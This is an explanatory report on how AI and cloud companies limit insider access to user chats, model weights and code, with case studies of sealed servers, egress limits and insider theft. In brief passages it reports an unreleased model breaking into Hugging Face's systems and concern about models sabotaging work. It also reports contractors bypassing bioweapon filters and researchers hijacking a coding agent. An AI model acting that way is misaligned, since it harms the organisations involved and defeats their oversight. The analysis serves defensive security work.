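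The veto also does not protect customers against subpoenas, though Microsoft says it tries to redirect these demands to the customer. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has its own version of Lockbox. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a guide from a firm that analyses the company's products, lists three cases in which Microsoft's staff may see content on Azure without asking the customer: emergencies, accidental exposure during other work, and legal demands.

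Lockbox's coverage of AI varies by product. The Azure version covers Azure OpenAI, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. But in Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps, Microsoft excludes features that run on Azure OpenAI unless it documents an exception. A company that switches Lockbox on could reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers every AI feature its staff use.

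An AI company could easily copy case-by-case approval for support. The app could ask the user to tap "allow" before a support worker opened a chat, and the permission could expire that evening. Approval would be much less useful for safety reviews, since someone planning an attack would refuse. Raters could ask too, but many users wouldn't answer, and the chats of those who agreed might differ from everyone else's.

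### Approvers who can't judge the work

Approval helps only if the approver can tell a reasonable request from a bad one. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had relied for nearly a decade on approvers who often couldn't. The US Defense Department lets only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents handle its sensitive data, but many of Microsoft's engineers live abroad, including in China. Microsoft therefore used US citizens with security clearances as "digital escorts". An engineer in China would send the commands for a repair, and an escort would paste them into the government's cloud.

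One job advertisement for escorts offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," an escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if someone ran a harmful program called "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". US government guidelines for on-site maintenance already required escorts to be technically qualified.

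Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data, that it trained the escorts, and that an internal Lockbox review checked whether requests were safe. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. ProPublica didn't report any case of an engineer using the arrangement to spy, and it relied partly on anonymous sources. But whoever reads a log has to understand the commands, just as an escort does.

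The Pentagon evidently found the defence unconvincing. In September 2025 it banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep a record of foreign engineers' maintenance work, ProPublica reported. Microsoft had repeatedly said it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers.

The law firm's approver in the Lockbox example can't judge much more than an escort can. They can check that the ticket is real and that somebody at the firm asked for help, but probably not whether the engineer needs to see the whole mailbox. The list of pre-approved commands may protect the firm more, because someone competent can examine each command once, without a customer waiting, and the engineer can't run anything else.

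A manager at an AI company could easily end up in the escort's position. If a researcher asks for 10,000 chats to study why a model gives bad medical advice, a manager who doesn't know the work can't tell whether 200 would be enough, and will probably say yes.

### How Apple shuts out its own staff

Apple has tried to make it impossible for staff to access user requests, which would leave managers with nothing to approve. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that, since 2024, have handled requests too demanding for an iPhone. A model can't answer a request without reading it, so Apple tried to block staff from seeing the data on the server where the model runs.

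The design depends on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from hardware of exactly which software it is running. The evidence contains a "measurement", a long number calculated from the program's code. If anyone changes even one character of the program, the number changes. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes the software. It enters the measurement of each version in a public log, from which it can't remove anything unnoticed, and releases the software itself for outsiders to inspect.
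2. A server proves what it is running. A security chip measures the code as the server starts and vouches for the result with a key that nobody can copy out of the chip.
3. The phone compares the measurement with the public log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it. The other machines in the data centre, which pass the request along, don't have the keys.
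4. A relay that another company runs hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use token shows that the request is genuine without showing whose it is.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, so administrators can't look inside even during an outage. It also left out general-purpose logs. Only a fixed set of measurements about the server's performance can leave the machine.
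6. The server deletes the request. Each restart also destroys the keys to its disk, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

The fourth step makes it hard to spy on a chosen person. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 20 of them at random. (Apple doesn't give these numbers.) An insider who corrupted one server could read at most 0.2% of requests and couldn't choose whose. To have an even chance of reading a particular person's next request, the insider would have to corrupt about 340 servers, and someone would probably notice.

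Apple still writes the software, so it could in principle release a version that copies requests to its staff. It would first have to enter that version in the public log. Researchers could later catch the change, but only if they checked, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, calls the design "far better than many other existing designs".

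In 2026 Apple began running some of this work in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps complete control of the software. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so that compromising one supplier is not enough to expose the data. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Axios points out that these protections don't apply when an iPhone user chooses to send a request to ChatGPT.

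### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google's version, Private AI Compute, lets outsiders check less. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. They conclude that the system gives users a high level of protection from malicious insiders. Even an administrator with deep access to many of the servers should get no user data.

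The same review found that Google as an organisation could still read the data if it decided to. A user's phone relies on a central Google system called Borg Prime to determine which servers are genuine, and Google's management could have Borg Prime approve a server that copies everything. The design should therefore stop a curious employee from reading the data, but it offers less protection against the company itself.

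The reviewers think some trust of this kind is unavoidable, because chip makers could always build in a way to extract the data. A mathematical technique allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, but according to Anderson and colleagues, modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks this technique can handle today.

The reviewers found only minor weaknesses. One was that the timing of messages might, under particular conditions, reveal who had sent a request. The reviewers did not cover the phone apps or the AMD hardware protection that some of the servers rely on. At launch, Google published measurements of its software and promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

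Meta's Private Processing is closer to Apple's design. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone checks each server against a log hosted by an outside company, Cloudflare, so Meta can't secretly change the software. Meta built the system to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for conversations with its chatbot. At launch these chats were text-only, and Meta doesn't save them.

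A chatbot is less useful if it forgets everything. In September, Meta described a design for its AI glasses that may give users an assistant that is private but still has a memory. The server encrypts whatever the glasses need to remember with a key that the user provides, and Meta stores the encrypted data but can't read it. When the wearer later asks about it, their device sends the key to a server that has passed the attestation check (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

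The most informative outside review of any of these systems is Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The firm examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. One would have let a malicious insider at Meta run extra code on a server without changing its measurement, so users' phones would still have trusted it. Another would have let someone who broke into a server a single time impersonate it indefinitely.

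Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and explained why it left eight minor ones. NCC Group reported another 21 in a separate review, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in how Meta had built the system, not in the underlying idea, and that other companies are likely to make similar mistakes. A claim that "not even we can read it" is much more credible after a hostile expert has tested it, because Meta could have described the system in much the same words before the audit, when an insider might still have found a way in.

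Amazon Web Services instead offers Nitro Enclaves, which are sealed sections of a rented server. The business renting the server chooses the software that runs inside, so a chatbot company that put its model in an enclave could protect chats from Amazon's staff but could still save every conversation itself. Users would be protected from that company only if they could check the software, as an iPhone does. Trail of Bits has also found potential bugs that could compromise these enclaves.

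| System | What it handles | Who can check the software | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Requests too demanding for the device | Outside researchers | The chips, and that someone inspects what Apple publishes |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Demanding AI tasks sent from phones | Mainly Google and auditors it hires | Google as a whole |
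| Meta Private Processing | WhatsApp AI features, Incognito Chat, AI glasses | Outside researchers, in part | The chips, and software that outsiders can't yet fully check |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Whatever the customer runs | The customer | Amazon's hardware and the customer's software |
| Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats | Consumer conversations | OpenAI or Anthropic | The company's policy and access controls |

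OpenAI and Anthropic still let some staff open consumer chats, which would be impossible if the chats ran on sealed servers like Apple's. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz still hoped in May 2026 that both would follow Meta. OpenAI had already announced plans for encryption that it couldn't bypass itself, but Barczentewicz warns that the encryption's value will depend on where the safety checks run and how openly they run. The encrypted storage that OpenAI previewed for businesses in August has an exception for legal demands, so OpenAI evidently keeps some way to decrypt it.

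### Chips, apps and bystanders

Sealed servers move much of the trust from the AI company's staff to its suppliers. Meta acknowledges that the NVIDIA chips it first used don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them, so someone standing at the server with rare equipment might be able to read data. AMD doesn't promise protection against certain attacks that infer secrets from how a chip behaves. A data centre technician could be able to try either kind of attack, but because of the anonymous routing, they normally wouldn't know whose requests the machine was handling.

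Users also have to trust the app on their phone, since it displays the chat in readable form. A malicious update could send a copy elsewhere before the chat is encrypted. Meta, Apple and Google each write the software that runs on the user's device, and an audit of the servers alone wouldn't catch such an update.

Private processing may keep recordings from Meta's glasses safe from the company's staff, but it does little for passers-by, who never agreed to be recorded. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) quotes Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, as saying that private processing is no answer to companies "pushing embedded surveillance systems out into the world".

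### Abuse that nobody can read

A company that can't read chats can't investigate them. If Jesse Van Rootselaar had described shootings in a mode like Incognito Chat, the model might have refused to continue, but OpenAI's employees would have had nothing to read, so they could not have discussed whether to call the police. The company would also have struggled to suspend the account, because the anonymous tokens are meant to stop it from linking a request to a person.

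Anthropic withdrew zero retention so that it could detect patterns across many chats. Those patterns would be even harder to find, because the server doesn't keep requests and can't identify who sent them.

Ordinary engineering becomes harder too. Pogorelec notes that Meta's engineers can't inspect a server's memory when something fails, so some faults will probably take longer to fix. Raters have no conversations to review. Meta also gives up the chance to use these conversations to target advertising, a real sacrifice for the company.

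Software can do part of the safety work inside the sealed server. Google runs filters there that check each answer against its policies before the user sees it. Meta's design allows classifiers too, but hides even the amount of data going to them, so that nobody outside can guess what they decided. These checks can block a request for help with a weapon, but they can't do much about a user who has already decided to hurt someone and doesn't need the answer.

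A company could go further and let a classifier send the most alarming chats to human reviewers. Barczentewicz calls this a worse design because users couldn't predict what would trigger it, determined abusers would learn to avoid it, and every exported chat would again be exposed to subpoenas, hackers and dishonest employees. The objection about abusers seems the weakest, since they can learn to avoid any safeguard and many don't bother. The objection about unpredictability is stronger, but ordinary chatbots already leave users just as uncertain, and about many more chats. The published software could also limit the damage, for example by capping the number of chats exported each day. Outsiders could verify that cap, unlike a promise in a privacy policy.

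User reports are another partial substitute. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can send the conversation to the company, and engineers can learn from it. Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption also rely on reports to catch abusers, because the victim has a copy of the threat. But a chatbot user planning violence is talking only to a model, so there is no victim in the conversation to report it.

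Meta has avoided much of the conflict by making unreadable chats optional. Most of its AI products still work without them, so the company can keep learning from those products. In September 2026, its personal agent, Muse, still allowed training on users' interactions by default. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised a "fully private mode" the month before, and the company said one was coming soon.

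Optional privacy complicates safety because people with something to hide have the most reason to turn it on. Some of them are planning crimes, but far more are probably worried about a symptom, a debt or their marriage. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what the private mode can do, for example by allowing text answers but not actions on the web. Text answers would still cover most of what worried users want to ask, provided they know the mode exists.

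## Who can reach model weights, training data and code

A sealed server can hide users' chats from an AI company's staff, but someone at the company still has to load the model onto it. Researchers and engineers work with the model's weights every day, so the company can't block all staff access to them. It can only limit who uses the weights, on which machines, and how fast someone could copy them off its systems.

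### Why weights are hard to fence off

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The training software regularly saves a full copy of the weights so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. Researchers load these copies to test the model, train it further or study how it works. Once the model is ready, engineers copy it to every data centre that will run it for users, some of which belong to cloud companies. By then there are many copies, and people at more than one company maintain the machines that hold them.

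Researchers sometimes still have model weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expects companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

Encryption protects the weights only while they are not in use, because a chip has to calculate with the decrypted numbers. Confidential computing could narrow this gap. The company would store the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that proved, through a process called attestation, that it was running approved software with no command for copying the weights out.

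*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, drawing on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights came eighth. Both are listed as work still to do, so developers presumably don't have either in full.

### The controls one by one

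Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added around the launch of its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own name for a set of protections.

The simplest control is to authorise fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorised person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, or of losing control of their account to someone who does. With 1,000 authorised people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 63%. With 100 people it is just under 10%, and with 20 it is 2%. Nobody knows the real figure for each person, but the risk clearly grows with the number of people authorised. Those who remain authorised could still steal the weights, and they probably know the systems best. The list of authorised people may also omit administrators who can give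 themselves access.

Anthropic limits access to model weights to a list of people and requires two-person authorisation. Anyone who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore doesn't get the weights, and an employee acting alone has to fool a colleague first.

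The approver is the weak point, as with Microsoft's digital escorts. A colleague at an AI company understands the work much better than the escorts did, but may be too trusting. After a year of approving a coworker's sensible requests, few people will study the next one closely. Two people who plan a theft together can approve each other's requests. The rule also covers only people who ask for access. The software that answers users presumably loads weights without approval, since servers have to be able to restart at any hour. An engineer who controls that software may not need to ask.

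Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on staff devices. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malicious program shouldn't start. Anthropic claims only that this restriction, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The restriction does little against insiders, because the ordinary programs engineers need for copying and moving files are presumably approved.

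Some changes to the code that protects the weights need extra reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature showing who made it. This makes it harder for one person to remove a safeguard unnoticed. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so it relies partly on one of its models to protect the weights of the others.

Decoys, or honeypots, such as temptingly named files that no project uses, avoid most of the false alarms that a hospital's log produces. Hardly anyone has a good reason to open one, so a single opening is worth investigating. But an insider who already knows where the real weights are can ignore the decoys.

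The strictest control is to keep weights on machines with no connection to outside networks. A thief then has to enter the building or recruit someone who works there. Anthropic says it may eventually need to isolate weights this way. Press reports from 2025 described OpenAI keeping some of its technology on offline computers and using fingerprint scanners to control entry to certain rooms. A chatbot has to receive questions and send answers, so a company can isolate a model in development more easily than one serving users. Isolation also doesn't stop people with access to the building from carrying out a disk.

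### How long a theft would take

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic calls its own limits preliminary and hopes to eventually make them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out unnoticed.

If a model's weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits), a thief could copy them out in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying them would take about 93 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

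Real file sizes are not public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a model's size among the confidential details that outside reviewers may not disclose. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number in half as many bits. This would cut the 93 days to about 46, but would usually make the model's answers somewhat worse.

The company can lower the cap only so far, because the chatbot's answers have to reach users. If it sends a billion answers a day at 2,000 bytes each, that is two terabytes a day, twice the size of the file in the example. A thief who could disguise weights as answers might hide them in that traffic. The company would need a much tighter cap for everything else and some way to check that the answer traffic contains only answers.

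The cap also doesn't restrain people authorised to move weights. At one megabit per second, copying the model to a new data centre would take three months, so the company needs a faster route for legitimate transfers. Anyone who can send weights along that route to a destination of their choice can steal them in hours. To guard against this, the company has to rely on a second approver and on somebody noticing the transfer.

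As Anthropic explained when it announced the limits, they take advantage of how large the weights are. The same cap would do very little for smaller secrets. The sizes below are invented but plausible:

| Material | Size | Time to leave at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| A million chats | 5 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| One user's chats | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds |
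| A short note on a training method | 10 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a scale that developers and policymakers now use to discuss how well a company protects its weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined each level by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop:

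| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state's spy agency, in a routine operation |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

Insiders first appear at SL3, but they matter at the higher levels too, because a spy agency can recruit or blackmail an employee.

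No developer appears to have publicly claimed to meet SL4 or SL5. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. It doesn't claim to have reached SL4 itself.

SL5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national "security sprint" to reach SL5, written by people who co-wrote the RAND report. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can defend itself against states. They want governments to share classified warnings with AI developers, and they want a vetting process designed for people with access to sensitive AI.

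### The insiders Anthropic left out

The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 lists "internal employees" among those it protects model weights against. But a footnote limits this to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have continuous access to such systems or can request temporary access. These categories depend on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department would count as a basic insider.

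Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

Anthropic considered two dangers. The first was that people with basic scientific training might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depends on large numbers of people getting a model without working safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, so the relatively few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. The second danger was AI that can do AI research. Here Anthropic worried mainly about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

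Critics objected that Anthropic had left out the people best placed to steal the weights. They also pointed to the phrase "systems that process model weights", which, read literally, could cover cloud company staff who run the data centres, or even their managers, as well as Anthropic's own researchers. In online discussion of the change, others replied that leaving a group out of the standard doesn't mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by someone in that group.

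That reply is fair. Two-person authorisation applies to these people, and Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its protections against them. The standard only means that Anthropic didn't claim to be "highly protected" against them. But the argument about numbers is weak, because the number of possible thieves matters less than what one of them could do. If a single employee posted the weights online, anyone with suitable computers could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't recall the file, although it could fix a jailbreak.

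### What Anthropic's 2026 policy adds

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic treats insiders very differently in the two lists.

Anthropic recommends that, once models can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, AI companies ensure that "even malicious employees" with the highest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require internal rules on using the models, and compartmentalisation, technical controls or monitoring. These measures should apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit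 to following them unilaterally".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy, Anthropic would have paused development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of the old policy's commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals.

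Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the models themselves. This could catch the authorised people whom an egress limit doesn't stop. It would also raise false alarms, as a hospital's log does, because a researcher copying weights for an experiment looks much like one copying them for a buyer. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

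Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes the full requirement to protect against insider threats only in its recommendations for the industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation to cover insiders up to the chief executive, but he read the policy too generously as now requiring protection against insider threats. The policy is still a real change from 2025, because Anthropic now acknowledges that a sufficiently advanced model would need protection from the people it had left out of ASL-3.

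The 2026 recommendations also cover misuse that controls on copying weights don't prevent, because insiders can often use internal versions of a model that have fewer safeguards than the public product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use one of its strongest models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

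### What other developers commit to

OpenAI is rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. It announced this in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, as well as criminals and states, but her statement sets no standard that an outsider could check.

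The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, so meeting SL2 would not ensure much protection from employees.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, restricts access to high-risk models to a core research team and the most dangerous ones to a small number of experts. Meta has published the weights of many other models for anyone to download, so insiders have no need to steal those weights.

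In August 2025 xAI wrote in its risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Such an actor could be an employee acting alone, but not one working for a foreign government. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so commitments from 2025 may be out of date.

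### OpenAI's code and research notes

Someone who wants to build a rival model can gain a lot without access to a company's model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't keep it in one guarded file. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The report identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge and proposes five levels of protection, modelled on the levels for weights.

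Five people cited in a November 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by AsiaOne, said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it.

The same people said that OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Some staff concluded from talks with leaders that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

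OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains only part of its code and no critical details of its models, such as the weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true, because a company can keep its weights and most sensitive projects apart and still leave hundreds of useful methods where any engineer can read them. An earlier break-in at OpenAI is consistent with this. In early 2023 a hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

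In 2026 outsiders showed they could reach OpenAI's monorepo too. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they combined two serious flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the monorepo, and the researchers got in through that connection. The attack took less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped without reading the source code.

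Hacktron's researchers wrote that they could in theory have reached employees' Slack messages and email as well. An AI agent that works on an employee's behalf needs much of that employee's access, and often keeps it while the employee is asleep. Companies have a reason to allow broad access, because an agent that can read all the code is better at changing it. They can let agents read widely but require a person to approve each change. That would protect the code from tampering, but somebody who took over the agent could still read everything the agent can read.

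OpenAI has started to respond. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, now leads an internal effort to secure its systems, according to two of Reuters' sources. One of them said that in August he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that single source is right, OpenAI probably considers the problem serious. On November 2 OpenAI announced that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would join a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

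### User chats inside the training data

Training data includes published text, material the company has bought or commissioned, and, at companies that train on them, users' chats. When a company copies a chat into its training data, the copy is stored outside the system that support staff and safety reviewers use to look up chats. A different group of people can reach that copy, under different controls.

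Researchers who prepare training data write programs to remove duplicates, mask personal details and discard poor material. They check the programs by reading samples of the input and output. A researcher who suspects that the filter is missing phone numbers, for example, has to search the data for them. Reading private details is therefore sometimes part of the job.

The public has little information about who these researchers are. Anthropic says only that there are few of them, and OpenAI hasn't given a figure. Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 protections is mostly about weights. Anthropic says there that its wider security programme also covers customer data, but gives no comparable detail, so outsiders can't tell whether reading training chats needs a second person's approval.

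An audit log is also less useful for training data than for individual chat logs. Suppose a company stores 10 million chats in 1,000 large files. A researcher who opens one file can read any of the 10,000 chats in it, but an ordinary log records only that they opened the file. From that log, the company couldn't tell a user who had read their chat. The company could make researchers view the data through a tool that displays one chat at a time and records each one. It could also let researchers' programs process whole files without displaying the text.

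Even if account names are removed, a researcher who can search the text could look for an ex-partner's employer and home town. This would look like ordinary work in a log that recorded files but not search terms.

Deleting a chat also becomes harder. The company would have to find every copy, including those in older versions of the dataset, and it may no longer know which user each chat came from. It also can't easily remove the chat's influence from a model already trained on it. Models sometimes memorise passages word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Companies have since taken steps to reduce memorisation, but anyone who steals the weights of a model trained on chats may also get fragments of what users wrote.

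## Theft, spying and sabotage by insiders

An insider can harm an AI company or its users by moving files or their contents somewhere the company doesn't control. An insider can also spy, which means collecting information for someone else, such as a foreign government, or change a model, its instructions or its training without permission. Such a change is sabotage if the aim is to do damage.

Under US law, stealing trade secrets is also economic espionage if the thief intends the theft to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will, even if that government never asked for anything.

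The best-known cases differ greatly in how well anyone has proved them. Juries have convicted two people, and most of the other cases rest on a company's word:

| Case | Act | Apparent motive | Access used | How it came to light | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Twitter employees, 2014–15 | Spying on users | Money, in one man's case | Staff access to account data | A tip from intelligence officials, according to the press | One convicted; one charged but out of reach |
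| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Taking files out, to benefit China | His own start-up | An engineer's normal permissions | Google noticed later uploads and searched his history | Convicted |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Altering training runs | Unconfirmed | An intern's access to training systems | Not public | Company's accusation and lawsuit |
| Grok's system prompt, 2025 | Altering a product | Unknown | Ability to edit the prompt | Users saw strange answers | Company's account |
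| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | Taking files out | A job at OpenAI, according to xAI | An engineer's normal permissions | xAI reviewed its logs | Allegation in a civil suit |
| OpenAI employee who went back to Apple, 2026 | Taking files out | Not established | Access to hardware files | A forensic search during a lawsuit | Allegation in a court filing |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Secret recording | Not stated | Entry to the building; no authority to enter the room | OpenAI staff found the device | Charged; released on bail |

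Most of these people used, or allegedly used, permissions their employers had given them. The list includes only people who were noticed, so it probably overrepresents careless people.

### Saudi recruits at Twitter

The clearest precedent for recruiting staff to obtain users' data is the Twitter case. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. According to US prosecutors, a Saudi official cultivated both men because the kingdom wanted to identify its anonymous critics. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Prosecutors say Alzabarah accessed data from more than 6,000 accounts, including over 30 that Saudi police had asked Twitter about.

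Neither man had to hack anything. Alzabarah's job gave him no reason to look at these accounts, but his login worked on them. The *New York Times* later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. Twitter put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The charges against Alzabarah remain allegations.

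The data at Twitter was mostly email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses people had logged in from, which was enough to find a critic. That critic's AI chat log could also show whom they trust, what they plan to publish and what they fear. A state can easily afford to pay an insider a few hundred thousand dollars for such access.

There appears to be no public case of an AI company's employee selling users' chats to a government. A government trying to recruit an employee for this would want an engineer or support worker who can look people up by name. A rater would be a poor recruit, because software chooses which chats raters see and hides the usernames.

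### Engineers who took files with them

Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. According to the indictment, during this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, writing that he wanted to help the country's computing power match the international level.

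According to the indictment, Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after noticing a later upload made from China. Ding said he had only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads from 2022. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance to make it look as if he was at work.

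A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The argument failed, but it has some basis in law, because a company can claim a trade secret only if it has taken reasonable measures to protect it. Very broad access can therefore weaken the company's case in court as well as make theft easier.

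xAI's claims against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, are still allegations. In August 2025 the company sued him for copying confidential files about Grok shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI says that he had just sold about $7 million of its stock, that a review of its security logs revealed the copying some two weeks later, and that he admitted taking files when it confronted him. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The case doesn't appear to have reached a trial.

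xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, and didn't let it amend the complaint again. The ruling doesn't decide whether any of those employees took something.

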